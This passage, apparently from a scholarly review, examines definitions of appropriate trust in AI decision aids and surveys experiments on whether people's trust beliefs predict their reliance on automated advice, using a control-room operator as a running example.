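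Experimenters can test whether operators separate trust in an aid from the perceived risk of relying on it by varying the aid's accuracy and the seriousness of a mistake independently, and asking operators how often they expect the aid to be right. If operators check the aid more when mistakes are more serious but their estimates stay the same, they are weighing a stable belief against the stakes. If their estimates also fall, theorists who define trust as a belief would have to explain why operators expect the same aid to be right less often, on the same evidence, when they have more to lose.

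## The Delft definition and the Trustworthiness Assessment Model

An operator who knows how bad a mistake would be and how much effort a check would take can work out how accurate the aid must be before she follows it unchecked. Knowing this threshold helps her only if her estimate of the aid's accuracy is roughly right. Researchers at Delft University of Technology define trust as a belief about trustworthiness and call it appropriate when the belief is correct. A second group, mostly in Germany, has described how people form these beliefs, and so where errors can arise.

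### Trust that equals trustworthiness

Mehrotra (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, a doctoral thesis from Delft, defines the trust of one party, x, in another, y. With the subscripts written out, the definition is:

T(x, y) = Bₓ[TW(y, x)]

TW(y, x) is the trustworthiness of y with respect to x, and Bₓ is x's belief about that trustworthiness. Trustworthiness depends on x because the same person can suit one truster and not another. In Mehrotra's example, Alice trusts Bob to babysit, and they agree that children should be in bed by eight. Charlie wants his children in bed by six, and Bob once questioned Charlie's honesty, so Charlie may reasonably trust Bob less even though Bob is equally good with both families' children.

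Centeio Jorge, van Zoelen and colleagues (2024), in *Appropriate context-dependent artificial trust in human-machine teamwork*, add the task, τ, and the configuration of the team, E, which includes who supervises whom and how long the team will exist:

T(x, y, τ, E) = Bₓ[TW(y, x, τ, E)]

If h is the human operator and a is the aid, her trust for a given task and team falls under one of three conditions:

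- Appropriate trust: Bₕ[TW(a, h)] = TW(a, h)
- Overtrust: Bₕ[TW(a, h)] > TW(a, h)
- Undertrust: Bₕ[TW(a, h)] < TW(a, h)

To apply these conditions, we need a scale for comparing the two sides. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, quote a definition that provides one. A "contract" is something specific that a person expects the system to do. Her trust is appropriate if she believes the system is as likely to fulfill the contract as it actually is. For a single task, this amounts to what Lee and See call calibration. If the contract is to name the right cause of a cooling alarm, and the aid does this 87 percent of the time, an operator who believes the figure is 95 percent overtrusts it by 8 percentage points.

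Because the definition includes the task, it can describe trust in the aid that is right about 95 percent of valve faults but only 55 percent of pump faults. An operator who expects 90 percent accuracy for both undertrusts it with valves and overtrusts it with pumps. She can do both because she holds a separate belief about each task, and each belief has its own correct value. Centeio Jorge and colleagues give the example of a machine that rightly believes a person can drive a car but wrongly believes the same person can fly a plane.

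The Delft definition is Hardin's strong version of the belief-based account written in symbols, so it faces the same objection. The shop owner believes that her employee is honest, so by this definition she trusts him completely, even though she switches on her camera. Centeio Jorge and colleagues begin by quoting Mayer's definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable. They replace it with a belief because they want something a machine can compute, and they leave the willingness to act to a later decision that also considers risk. This is sensible for checking whether an operator's estimate is right, but it doesn't answer Keren's objection.

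An operator's belief can also be correct by luck. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues therefore distinguish appropriate trust from *warranted* trust, which is caused by the system's trustworthiness. For example, an operator might put the aid's accuracy at 87 percent because its voice sounds competent. She would be right today, but she would probably still say 87 percent after a sensor had failed.

The Delft researchers hope that AI systems will help people avoid such errors by reporting their own trustworthiness. This requires a system to estimate its trustworthiness correctly. In their inequality for overtrust, Centeio Jorge and colleagues compare the person's belief with the system's own estimate. If the aid reported 90 percent accuracy on pumps and the operator believed it, she would not count as overtrusting it under this inequality, although the aid is right about pumps only 55 percent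 of the time. Mehrotra's thesis compares the person's belief with the system's actual trustworthiness, which is the better test.

### Cues and the operator's list of requirements

Neither formula explains how the operator would come to believe that the aid is right about 90 percent of pump faults. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, address this with the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which they adapt from psychological research on how people judge personality. We can't observe extraversion directly, so we infer it from signs such as talkativeness and colourful clothes. In the same way, people infer a system's *actual trustworthiness* from *cues* such as its outputs, its manual or the maker's logo, and their estimate is its *perceived trustworthiness*.

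In this model, actual trustworthiness is how well a system's characteristics meet a particular person's standards. Schlicker and colleagues compare these standards to a list of requirements. A novice who wants a diagnostic system to do better than she would alone may find 85 percent accuracy sufficient, while an expert may need 95 percent. A system's trustworthiness can also differ between people with identical standards. Suppose two patients, one with light skin and one with dark skin, both require a system to classify melanomas with 90 percent accuracy. If it achieves 95 percent on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin, it is trustworthy only for the patient with light skin.

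Suppose the operator diagnoses 70 percent of faults correctly herself and requires the aid to do better. It then meets her standard for valves (95 percent) but not for pumps (55 percent). To find out that it falls short on pumps, she needs a *relevant* cue, meaning one that indicates how good the aid is with pumps. The aid's record on past pump faults is relevant, but its humanlike voice is not, because a vendor could add the same voice to an aid that was always wrong.

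The relevant cue must also be *available*. If the vendor tested the aid on pumps but published only the overall figure of 87 percent, the operator can't discover the weakness from the manual. Even if the pump results are available, she has to *detect* them. They might be behind a faint link on a screen she has never opened, and she is unlikely to look for it while an alarm is sounding.

Finally, she has to *use* the cue properly. She may read that the aid got 11 of the last 20 pump faults right but give more weight to two impressive diagnoses she saw herself. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that laypeople's opinions of a system depend more on a few personal experiences than on large-scale tests. They also describe a first-error effect, in which an error lowers people's opinion of a system more if it comes early. If the aid had got its first two pump faults wrong in front of her, she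 might have gone on underrating it on valve faults too.

A failure at any of these steps could leave the operator believing that the aid is 87 percent accurate with pumps, so a researcher who asked only for her estimate couldn't tell which step had failed. But each failure needs a different remedy. If test results are missing, the vendor has to publish them. If they are hard to find, the plant can move them onto the alarm screen. Training will help only if the operator has seen the results and misread them.

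She is also not to blame for every false estimate. Schlicker and colleagues, like McLeod, distinguish between an accurate estimate and a justified one. If the vendor never released the results for pumps, her estimate of 87 percent is inaccurate but justified, because she made good use of the cues she had.

The Delft researchers equate trust with this assessment, but Schlicker and colleagues follow Mayer in treating it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which begins when a person has seen enough signs of trustworthiness to pass her own threshold. Suppose two operators are each satisfied that an aid meets six of ten equally important requirements, know that it fails one, and are unsure about the other three. If one operator needs to be satisfied about five requirements and the other about seven, only the first will trust the aid, even though their beliefs are the same. A further threshold,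 which depends on the stakes, determines whether a person who trusts the aid also acts on its advice.

Trust in this model still requires some belief that the system is trustworthy, so the model is closer to Keren's version of the belief-based account than to Hardin's. But a person with a very low threshold could trust a system while uncertain about nearly everything on her list. She would resemble the person in the trust circle, who falls without first concluding that anyone will catch her.

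### Assessments that pass from person to person

Most operators never test an aid before using it. They depend on cues that come from other people's assessments, such as a designer's documentation, a certificate or a colleague's recommendation. Schlicker and colleagues call these *secondary cues*. Such cues save operators a lot of work, but each reflects the standards of whoever produced it.

The vendor's engineers might want the control room's new aid to beat the previous version, and report that it does, with 87 percent accuracy. A certification body that requires 85 percent then gives the aid a label. The plant's manager, who mainly wants fewer shutdowns, sees the label and tells staff that the aid is excellent. Everyone has been honest, but the engineers' single accuracy number hid the 55 percent figure for pumps. The operator would have to trace the manager's praise back to the original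 tests to find that figure.

She might also count the same evidence several times. If the label, the manager's speech and two colleagues' recommendations all derive from the vendor's test, together they give her little more reason to trust the aid than one of them would alone. Tim and Tom made this mistake when each doctor took the other's opinion as evidence.

Some secondary cues are deliberately false. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. For honest cues, they suggest that people state the standards behind their assessments and perhaps give performance figures an expiry date. A label such as "tested on valve faults only, valid until the next sensor change" would be much more useful to the operator than "trustworthy AI".

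### Estimates that drift while accuracy stays the same

People can misjudge a system's accuracy even when they see all its outputs and can tell which are wrong. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments with a system whose accuracy stayed at 80 percent. Participants reviewed its outputs in three rounds and estimated its accuracy after each round, without counting the errors.

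In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed a system that marked human faces in photographs, with 30 photographs per round. Some only reported whether each result was correct, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. On average, participants thought the system was less accurate in the third round than in the first.

In the second experiment, 144 people reviewed a system that judged whether passages came from history or computer science textbooks. The system highlighted the five words that most influenced its decision. This time their estimates rose from each round to the next. The third experiment repeated the second with 94 students and varied the order of the passages, and estimates again rose between the first and last rounds.

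Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference arises because choosing words is more subjective than finding faces. A box either contains a face or doesn't, so correcting boxes draws attention to obvious mistakes. But people can reasonably disagree about which five words best reveal a passage's subject, and the researchers suggest that participants gradually came to accept the system's reasoning about the words.

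This is possible, but the experiments don't isolate subjectivity. The text experiments also had half as many items per round and used a system that showed reasons for its decisions. Whether a passage came from a history textbook is as objective as whether a photograph contains a face. Estimates also rose among participants who gave the text system no feedback, so giving subjective feedback can't be the whole explanation.

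The evidence that feedback itself changes beliefs is weaker than it appears from the abstract. In the expanded first experiment, the type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy, although according to the abstract, giving feedback on the objective task lowered both. People who redrew boxes did judge more often that the system had got worse over time. Telling participants that the system was learning from their feedback made no significant difference to any of these measures.

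The drift in the estimates is the firmer result, and it matters because operators also form impressions without counting. An operator who has merely got used to an aid might come to think it is improving. The plant could prevent this by displaying a running tally of the aid's correct diagnoses for each kind of fault.

### What a system's wording leaves out

When a system answers in sentences, the wording is another cue. Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared three large language models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers after reading the models' explanations. The models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely than people's confidence did (the calibration gap) and better separated right answers from wrong ones (the discrimination gap).

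A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. Suppose a system is right 80 percent of the time and an operator is 80 percent confident in every answer. Her confidence is correct on average but doesn't help her choose which answers to check. If she were 95 percent confident in most of the right answers and 40 percent confident in most of the wrong ones, she would know to check the answers she was less confident in.

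Both gaps narrowed when Steyvers and colleagues selected explanations whose wording reflected the model's confidence. People's confidence moved closer to the models' accuracy, although it generally remained less well calibrated than the models' own. Steyvers and colleagues applied their selection rule to the data from their second experiment, so the result shows what better wording could achieve rather than how people would respond to a system that chose its wording as they used it.

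In terms of the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, the language models contained a relevant cue that their usual explanations didn't make available. This supports the Delft idea that systems can help people trust them appropriately, as long as a system's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

### Recommendations with no correct answer

Some advice can't be scored as right or wrong. Suppose the operator asks a language model whether to replace a worn valve now or at the next planned shutdown. There is no record of how often such recommendations were correct, because reasonable engineers could weigh the costs differently and nobody will see what would have happened under the other choice.

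Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, published in September, propose asking how widely a recommendation holds instead. They define four levels of "epistemic warrant", and assign a recommendation to one of them by looking for changes that make the model reverse its preference:

| Test | What the operator might ask about the valve | Level if the model first reverses here |
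|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same question ten more times | No warrant |
| Rewording | The options in the opposite order, or which option is worse | No warrant |
| Narrower cases | The same question about a valve on a tank of flammable liquid | Conditional warrant |
| Broader or related cases | The same question about valves in other plants | Basic warrant |

A recommendation that survives every test has strong warrant. If the model recommends waiting, but the recommendation changes when the liquid is flammable, the operator has learned that she must find out what is in the tank before she follows the advice. She couldn't have learned this from a general score for the model's accuracy.

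Vardi and Sedoc tested the method on 100 two-option questions about everyday and professional decisions. About 21 people independently answered each question. Recommendations with stronger warrant tended to be on questions where people agreed more, and the relationship was statistically significant for six of the seven language models. The levels also contained information that the models' stated confidence didn't. In a separate set of 40 questions, which experts had sorted or reviewed in advance, the average level assigned generally rose in the expected order.

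But stable advice can still be bad. A model trained mostly on valve manufacturers' brochures might recommend immediate replacement in every test, and the method would give its recommendation strong warrant. Agreement among people doesn't rule this out, since they may have read the same brochures. The operator can conclude only that the recommendation doesn't depend on the details she varied, not that it is right.

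### Why the belief must name a model and a setting

The level a recommendation receives can also depend on the model that gives it, as can how far a factual answer deserves belief. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent AI testing firm, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. The firm argued that tests without such a penalty encourage models to attempt every question. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

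At the test's launch, all but three models were more likely to make up an answer to a difficult question than to get it right. By autumn 2026, two Google models had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis's list, at 4 percent. They were Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, where "effort" means how much computation a model spends on an answer. The other leading models all had rates of at least 8 percent, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answered the most questions correctly.

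To see how much the rate of guessing matters, imagine four models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly but guess at different rates on the other 30:

| Imagined model | Rate of guessing | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Chance that an answer it gives is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1 | 98% |
| B | 10% | 3 | 96% |
| C | 50% | 15 | 82% |
| D | 60% | 18 | 80% |

An operator who believes "AI is right about 90 percent of the time when it answers" would underrate A and B and overrate C and D. If the stakes require her to be more than 95 percent sure, she can follow A and B without checking, but not C or D, although all four have learned the same number of answers.

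The setting can also affect a model's accuracy. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly at maximum effort and 77 percent two settings lower. The difference between versions can be larger. Claude Fable 5.1's best result on an earlier list from Artificial Analysis was 67 percent, though the firm may have changed the test in between. A vendor could change the model or the setting overnight without changing anything on the operator's screen, and her belief would then be about a system she no longer uses.

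A low rate of guessing doesn't make a model competent. The autumn list also has LFM3-1.7B at 8 percent, and this very small model presumably has to decline many more questions. None of these figures shows how often a model will guess about a cooling alarm, because the test covers general knowledge. The operator still needs a record of how this model, with these settings, performs on her plant's faults.

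### Whether there is anything for the belief to match

The Delft condition requires a belief to equal actual trustworthiness, but it is doubtful that actual trustworthiness has a single value. Schlicker and colleagues hold that a system has a separate actual trustworthiness for each person assessing it, and that nobody can measure any of them perfectly. Mehrotra acknowledges that comparing a belief with actual trustworthiness is difficult because beliefs are subjective and the trusted party may have hidden motives. If there is no definite value for the belief to match, calling trust "appropriate" seems to mean little.

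Part of this problem comes from combining separate qualities into one score. Centeio Jorge and colleagues, who are mainly interested in how machines should assess people, suggest treating trustworthiness as a weighted sum of ability, benevolence and integrity. Suppose ability and integrity each count for half, and a system scores 0.9 for ability and 0.5 for integrity, which makes 0.7 overall. Someone who believes it scores 0.5 for ability and 0.9 for integrity also arrives at 0.7. Her trust is appropriate by the Delft condition, although she is badly wrong about both qualities. It would be better to compare each belief with the quality it is about.

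The dependence on personal standards is less of a problem than it looks, because the novice and the expert can agree that a system is 85 percent accurate and disagree only about whether that is enough. Combining the questions of how accurate a system is and whether that is enough also has the odd consequence, which Schlicker and colleagues accept, that the system's actual trustworthiness rises if people lower their standards. An operator who stopped expecting the aid to beat her own 70 percent accuracy could thus make it trustworthy with pumps even though it still got 45 percent of them wrong. She can avoid this by first estimating the aid's accuracy and then separately deciding how much accuracy the situation requires.

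For a specific task, then, the aid has an actual level of trustworthiness for the operator's belief to match, though nobody can know it exactly. If the aid has been right about 87 of 100 alarms, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79 to 92 percent. The operator therefore can't be expected to match it exactly, and she doesn't need to, because a small error matters only if it changes what she should do.

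Deciding which past cases to count is a harder problem. The aid may be right about 87 percent of all alarms, 55 percent of pump faults, and two out of three pump faults in cold weather. If a pump may have failed on a cold night, all three figures are correct, and none is uniquely the probability that the aid is right this time. The narrowest group is the most similar to the case at hand, but three faults are far too few to support an estimate. The operator has to choose a group that is similar enough and large enough, and two careful operators could choose differently.

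There may be no such group for motives. The operator can have a true or false belief that the vendor would tell her about a serious defect, but there is no series of past defects from which to calculate a percentage. The objection therefore succeeds against a single score for trustworthiness, including one that covers both competence and motives. It has much less force against the belief that this aid, with its current model and settings, names the right cause of pump faults about 55 percent of the time, because the plant's records can show that belief to be roughly right or clearly wrong.

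## Army aviators and advice-takers, and whether belief predicts reliance

An operator's estimate of an aid's accuracy can help her only if it affects what she does with the aid's advice. Muir and Moray found a high correlation between trust and use in their milk plant, but later studies have mostly found a weaker one. Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed this research in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation across people was quite low.

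In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found no relationship between trust and reliance. At the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, they tested 17 active-duty Army aviators, who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators did four simulated jobs at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could hand any of these jobs to an automatic system, which was about 70 percent accurate in two of the trials and 90 percent accurate in the other two.

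Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. After each trial, they rated the automation they had just used on a 12-item checklist that covered both trust and distrust. They also reported their workload several times during each trial by moving a slider. The software recorded when they turned the automation on and how long they left it on.

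Aviators with a stronger general tendency to trust automation gave this automation higher ratings. But neither their general trust nor their trust in this system predicted how long they used it. They used it about as much when it was 70 percent accurate as when it was 90 percent. An extra 10 percent of the time on automatic went with about one more point on the task score, but using it didn't make the work feel easier.

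### Delegation and compliance

Ranes and colleagues distinguish two ways an aviator can start using automation: turning it on without a prompt (*delegation*) and turning it on after one (*compliance*). The prompt appeared when performance on one of the tasks fell below a set level. Trust did not predict delegation or compliance, although other factors did.

How often the aviators delegated depended on the job. Each of the 17 aviators completed four trials, which gave them 68 opportunities in total to delegate each job. They delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Ranes and colleagues suggest that people hand over resource management and tracking more readily because those jobs need continuous attention.

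Compliance depended on workload instead. Aviators' average workload rating was 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they ignored one. An overloaded aviator has a good reason to accept help regardless of her opinion of it.

Delegation and compliance both led to longer use of the automation, but the estimated effect was larger for delegation (0.309 versus 0.193). Ranes and colleagues conclude that people make more use of automation they have chosen for themselves. That is plausible, but timing may also explain the difference, because an aviator could delegate a job at the start of a trial, whereas a prompt came only after performance had dropped, when less time was left. The difference could also be due to chance, since the two estimates are less than two standard errors apart if we treat them as independent.

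Trust was no more closely related to delegation than to compliance. This is surprising, because delegation looks like the better sign of trust. Someone who responds to a prompt may be doing little more than following an order, like the sergeant who stops taking precautions because his captain told him to.

Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap", but 17 people are too few to establish one. A study of this size would detect a true correlation of 0.25 between aviators' general trust and their use of automation only about one time in six. The results are evidence against a very strong relationship like the one in the milk plant, but a modest one is still possible.

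### Following advice often and following it well

The time an aviator spends on automatic shows how much she relies on a system, but not whether she relies on it at the right moments. Two common measures of reliance on advice have the same limitation, because neither depends on whether the advice was right. The *agreement rate* is how often a person's final answer matches the AI's, and the *switch rate* is how often she changes her first answer after the AI disagrees.

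Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios that do. A person first answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and answers again. The ratios are:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers she corrects after right advice ÷ all her wrong first answers that were followed by right advice
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers she keeps despite wrong advice ÷ all her right first answers that were followed by wrong advice

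Both range from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew when to follow the AI would score 1 on each.

Suppose two operators each diagnose 100 alarms, and each alarm has only two possible causes. Each operator would be right 70 times on her own, and so would the aid. Each operator and the aid are both right about 50 alarms and both wrong about 10. They disagree about the other 40, and each is right about 20 of those. Both operators keep their answer when the aid agrees, and switch to the aid's answer in half of the disagreements.

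| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that match the aid's | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong first answers corrected, out of 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Right first answers kept, out of 20 | 16 | 10 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Final answers that are right | 82 | 70 |

The operators follow the aid equally often, but only the first does better than she or the aid would alone. Compared with always following the aid, she gains 16 correct answers by keeping her own and loses 4 by rejecting the aid's correct diagnoses, a net gain of 12. The second operator gains 10 and loses 10, which is no better than tossing a coin whenever operator and aid disagree.

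Both operators could correctly believe that the aid is right 70 percent of the time, but the first must also have some sense of which diagnoses to doubt. Researchers will miss this if they ask her only how much she trusts the aid in general.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the alarms on which the operator and the aid agree from the start, because the aid then only confirms what she already thinks. Other researchers include them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, ten of which used an older method that counts any final answer matching wrong advice as overreliance. By that method, the first operator over-relied on 14 of the aid's 30 wrong diagnoses, although the aid changed her mind on only 4 of them. Ten other experiments used the ratios from Schemmer and colleagues, and the remaining two used a third method, which sorts all cases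 by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or harmful.

Researchers mostly measured trust itself with questionnaires. Five of the 22 experiments used a standard questionnaire on trust in automation, and four used other ratings of perceived trust. Raees and Papangelis argue that such ratings can't replace measures of behaviour, since a person may express high trust in a system just because it usually agrees with her. They also note that 20 of the experiments used novices and 7 used a simulated AI system, so the results may not carry over to experienced operators.

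### How much of reliance trust accounts for

Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios on 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI judged half of the 16 reviews correctly. People who trusted it more corrected slightly more of their mistakes when its advice was right, but kept slightly fewer of their correct answers when its advice was wrong. The standardized effects were 0.06 and −0.05. We would expect effects in these directions if trust is a general belief in the AI's accuracy, because such a belief makes all its advice more persuasive, right or wrong.

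Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance from 30 to 39 percent. Average trust stayed almost the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it. The highlighting therefore seems to have changed what people thought of particular reviews but not their opinion of the AI.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, found a somewhat stronger link between trust and behaviour. In their experiment, 298 people played staff in a university support office and predicted which of 15 students would drop out. A simulated AI gave a prediction for each student and was wrong about four. Participants rated their trust afterwards, and these ratings correlated at 0.25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so trust accounted for only about 6 percent of the variation in either.

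Half of the participants had to answer before they saw the AI's prediction, which is needed to calculate the ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. Spillner and colleagues found that these participants were more likely to accept wrong advice, whereas Schemmer and colleagues had worried that answering first might make people cling to their first answers. Asking for a first answer may therefore change the behaviour researchers want to measure, though it isn't clear in which direction.

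*Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, reports a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's advice, the strongest link in these recent studies. People who trusted the AI less made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". This fits Keren's claim that trusting someone involves seeing a reason not to check up on them.

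### Similar trust, different behaviour

Groups can also report nearly the same trust but behave quite differently. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people to review alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. The participants had experience with AI or machine learning, but weren't necessarily drone operators. An AI system gave a verdict on each of 20 alerts and was wrong about six. One group saw only the verdicts, a second could also explore explanations on a dashboard, and a third could ask a chatbot for the same explanations.

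| | Verdicts only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

The dashboard and chatbot groups reported almost the same trust (4.20 and 4.23), but when the AI was wrong, the chatbot group kept far fewer of their right answers (0.11, compared with 0.29). Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the AI's verdicts easier to accept without examining the evidence. The worry is reasonable, but with 19 people in each group, the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. The drop from 0.57 to 0.11 is much clearer.

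Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but the achievement was modest. Accepting every verdict would have given the right answer on 14 of the 20 alerts, or 70 percent, and the chatbot group did almost exactly that well.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found a similar pattern among future officers. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were also young and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

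On the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Yet the cadets scored slightly higher on trust in AI, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the public. In the combined sample, people's beliefs about AI didn't significantly predict whether they followed wrong advice.

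Kahn and colleagues report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of rounds. These figures probably exaggerate people's resistance to AI because, judging by the number of rounds, they include rounds in which someone's first answer already matched the advice, leaving nothing to change. The ratios from Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain why cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of their practice answers right compared with the public's 52 percent. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, when people had far more experience of what AI gets wrong.

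### What the questionnaires measured

The belief-based account is about trust, not everything that affects reliance, so it wouldn't be refuted even if trust and behaviour were completely uncorrelated. But the gap matters to researchers who use the account to explain why people follow or ignore a decision aid. If beliefs about an aid have little effect on what people do, sorting trust factors by the beliefs they produce won't explain much.

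Perhaps people do act on their beliefs, but the questionnaires fail to capture them. The West Point survey's trust score, for example, combines seven statements about AI, including one that it is exciting. The share of cadets who found AI exciting exceeded the share who didn't by 79.5 percentage points, compared with 61.6 points among the public. But the public agreed on balance that AI is more accurate than humans, by 26.6 points, while the cadets disagreed by 6.9. The cadets were more enthusiastic about AI but less convinced of its accuracy, and the two differences largely cancelled out in the overall score. We would expect such doubts about accuracy in people who resist wrong advice.

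The aviators' checklist had a similar weakness, because they completed it once per trial for the automation of all four jobs together. An aviator who trusted the system with resource management but not with communications could only give it a middling score. The large differences in how often aviators delegated each job might partly reflect differences in trust, so some of the apparent effect of the task could be an effect of trust.

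Other questionnaires measure something too similar to the behaviour they are supposed to predict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same correlation of 0.425 as the fact-checking study, but interprets the trust scale as "essentially measuring subjective reliance". The scale covers people's intentions as well as their beliefs. If someone says she would act on the AI's advice and then does, this shows that she predicted her own behaviour well, but not that she acted on a belief about the AI's competence.

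Behaviour can be hard to measure too. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, each person's agreement rate came from only 15 decisions. Even if everyone had been equally likely to agree with the AI, chance alone could have produced a standard deviation of up to about 0.11 in these rates, and the observed standard deviation was 0.125. Much of the variation may therefore have been noise, which no measure of trust could have predicted, so the true relationship could be considerably stronger than the correlation of 0.25 suggests.

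If poor measurement explains most of the gap, the gap doesn't count against the belief-based account, but the account also loses some of its apparent support. A questionnaire that mixes enthusiasm, intentions and opinions about accuracy can't show that trust depends on belief, or that behaviour doesn't. Asking aviators just before each trial how often they expect the automation to get each job right would be more informative.

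### When a belief matters but doesn't show in a correlation

Better questionnaires wouldn't close the gap completely, because people also rely on a system for reasons unrelated to how good they think it is, such as the aviators' workload. In *Personalized to Persuade*, trust in the AI's competence had an effect of 0.209 on people's final decisions, compared with 0.479 for the opinion they held before consulting it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, distinguishes automation that is always present from automation that a person can turn on or off. When it is always present, its accuracy, the difficulty of the task, and people's earlier experience with it and trust in it all influence how much they depend on it.

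Reliance can also depend on belief even when the two don't correlate. Suppose the stakes justify following the aid unchecked when an operator is more than 75 percent sure it is right. Ten operators estimate its accuracy at between 80 and 95 percent, and all ten follow it. Because they all behave the same way, a researcher would find no correlation between their estimates and their behaviour. Yet each operator follows the aid because of her estimate, and would start checking its advice if her estimate fell to 70 percent.

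This may have happened with the aviators. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators regarded both 70 and 90 percent accuracy as "good enough" when they had four jobs to do at once. In that case, their beliefs would have affected their behaviour only if the automation had been much worse. They may also not have noticed the difference, since they spent only about ten minutes with each version.

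Changing people's beliefs is therefore a better test of whether beliefs affect reliance than comparing people who already hold different beliefs. Kahn and colleagues told participants that the source of the advice was either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. Cadets switched answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the source was well tested and in 4.6 percent when told it was still being tested. Members of the public switched about equally often, in 11.7 and 11.4 percent of rounds.

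Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied the evidence participants had about an assistant's reliability. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed some of them with a language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue consistently for right answers with some participants and for wrong answers with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the helpful assistant 67 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 21 percent. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38 percent of the time and the unhelpful one 48 percent, and the difference had no clear connection with whether the assistant had argued for right answers.

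These results support the view that people's beliefs about an advisor affect what they do, at least when they have evidence on which to base those beliefs. The results don't show how large the effect is in a busy cockpit or control room. If other causes are usually stronger there, the belief-based account could be right about trust but of little use for predicting which operator will open the bypass.

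### Relying on a source one distrusts

Some people rely on a system even though they think poorly of it. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't trust her bank adviser but decides that following his advice is still her best option. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained about AI's made-up answers, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. They turned to human experts less, even though they trusted them more, partly because of social barriers.

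The belief-based account fits these students, who said that they didn't trust the AI. But they are a problem for researchers who call the agreement rate "behavioural trust", because by that measure students who constantly use an AI they consider unreliable trust it a great deal. Ferrario's account has a milder version of this problem, because it implies that they trust the AI at least a little.

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, one group of 37 people discussed four questions with an assistant that argued for the wrong answer every time, and they learned the correct answer after each conversation. On a fifth question, 61 percent still switched to the assistant's answer. About 40 percent might have switched by chance because they were so unsure of their own answers, but the difference between the two figures was statistically significant. Yet afterwards, the group rated their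 likelihood of following the assistant's advice in a real situation at an average of only 2.5 out of 7. They rated how often it had been wrong at 5.6 out of 7.

They may have thought better of the assistant when they took its advice, since they gave these ratings after learning the answer to the fifth question. But they had already seen it fail four times, so probably few of them considered it reliable.

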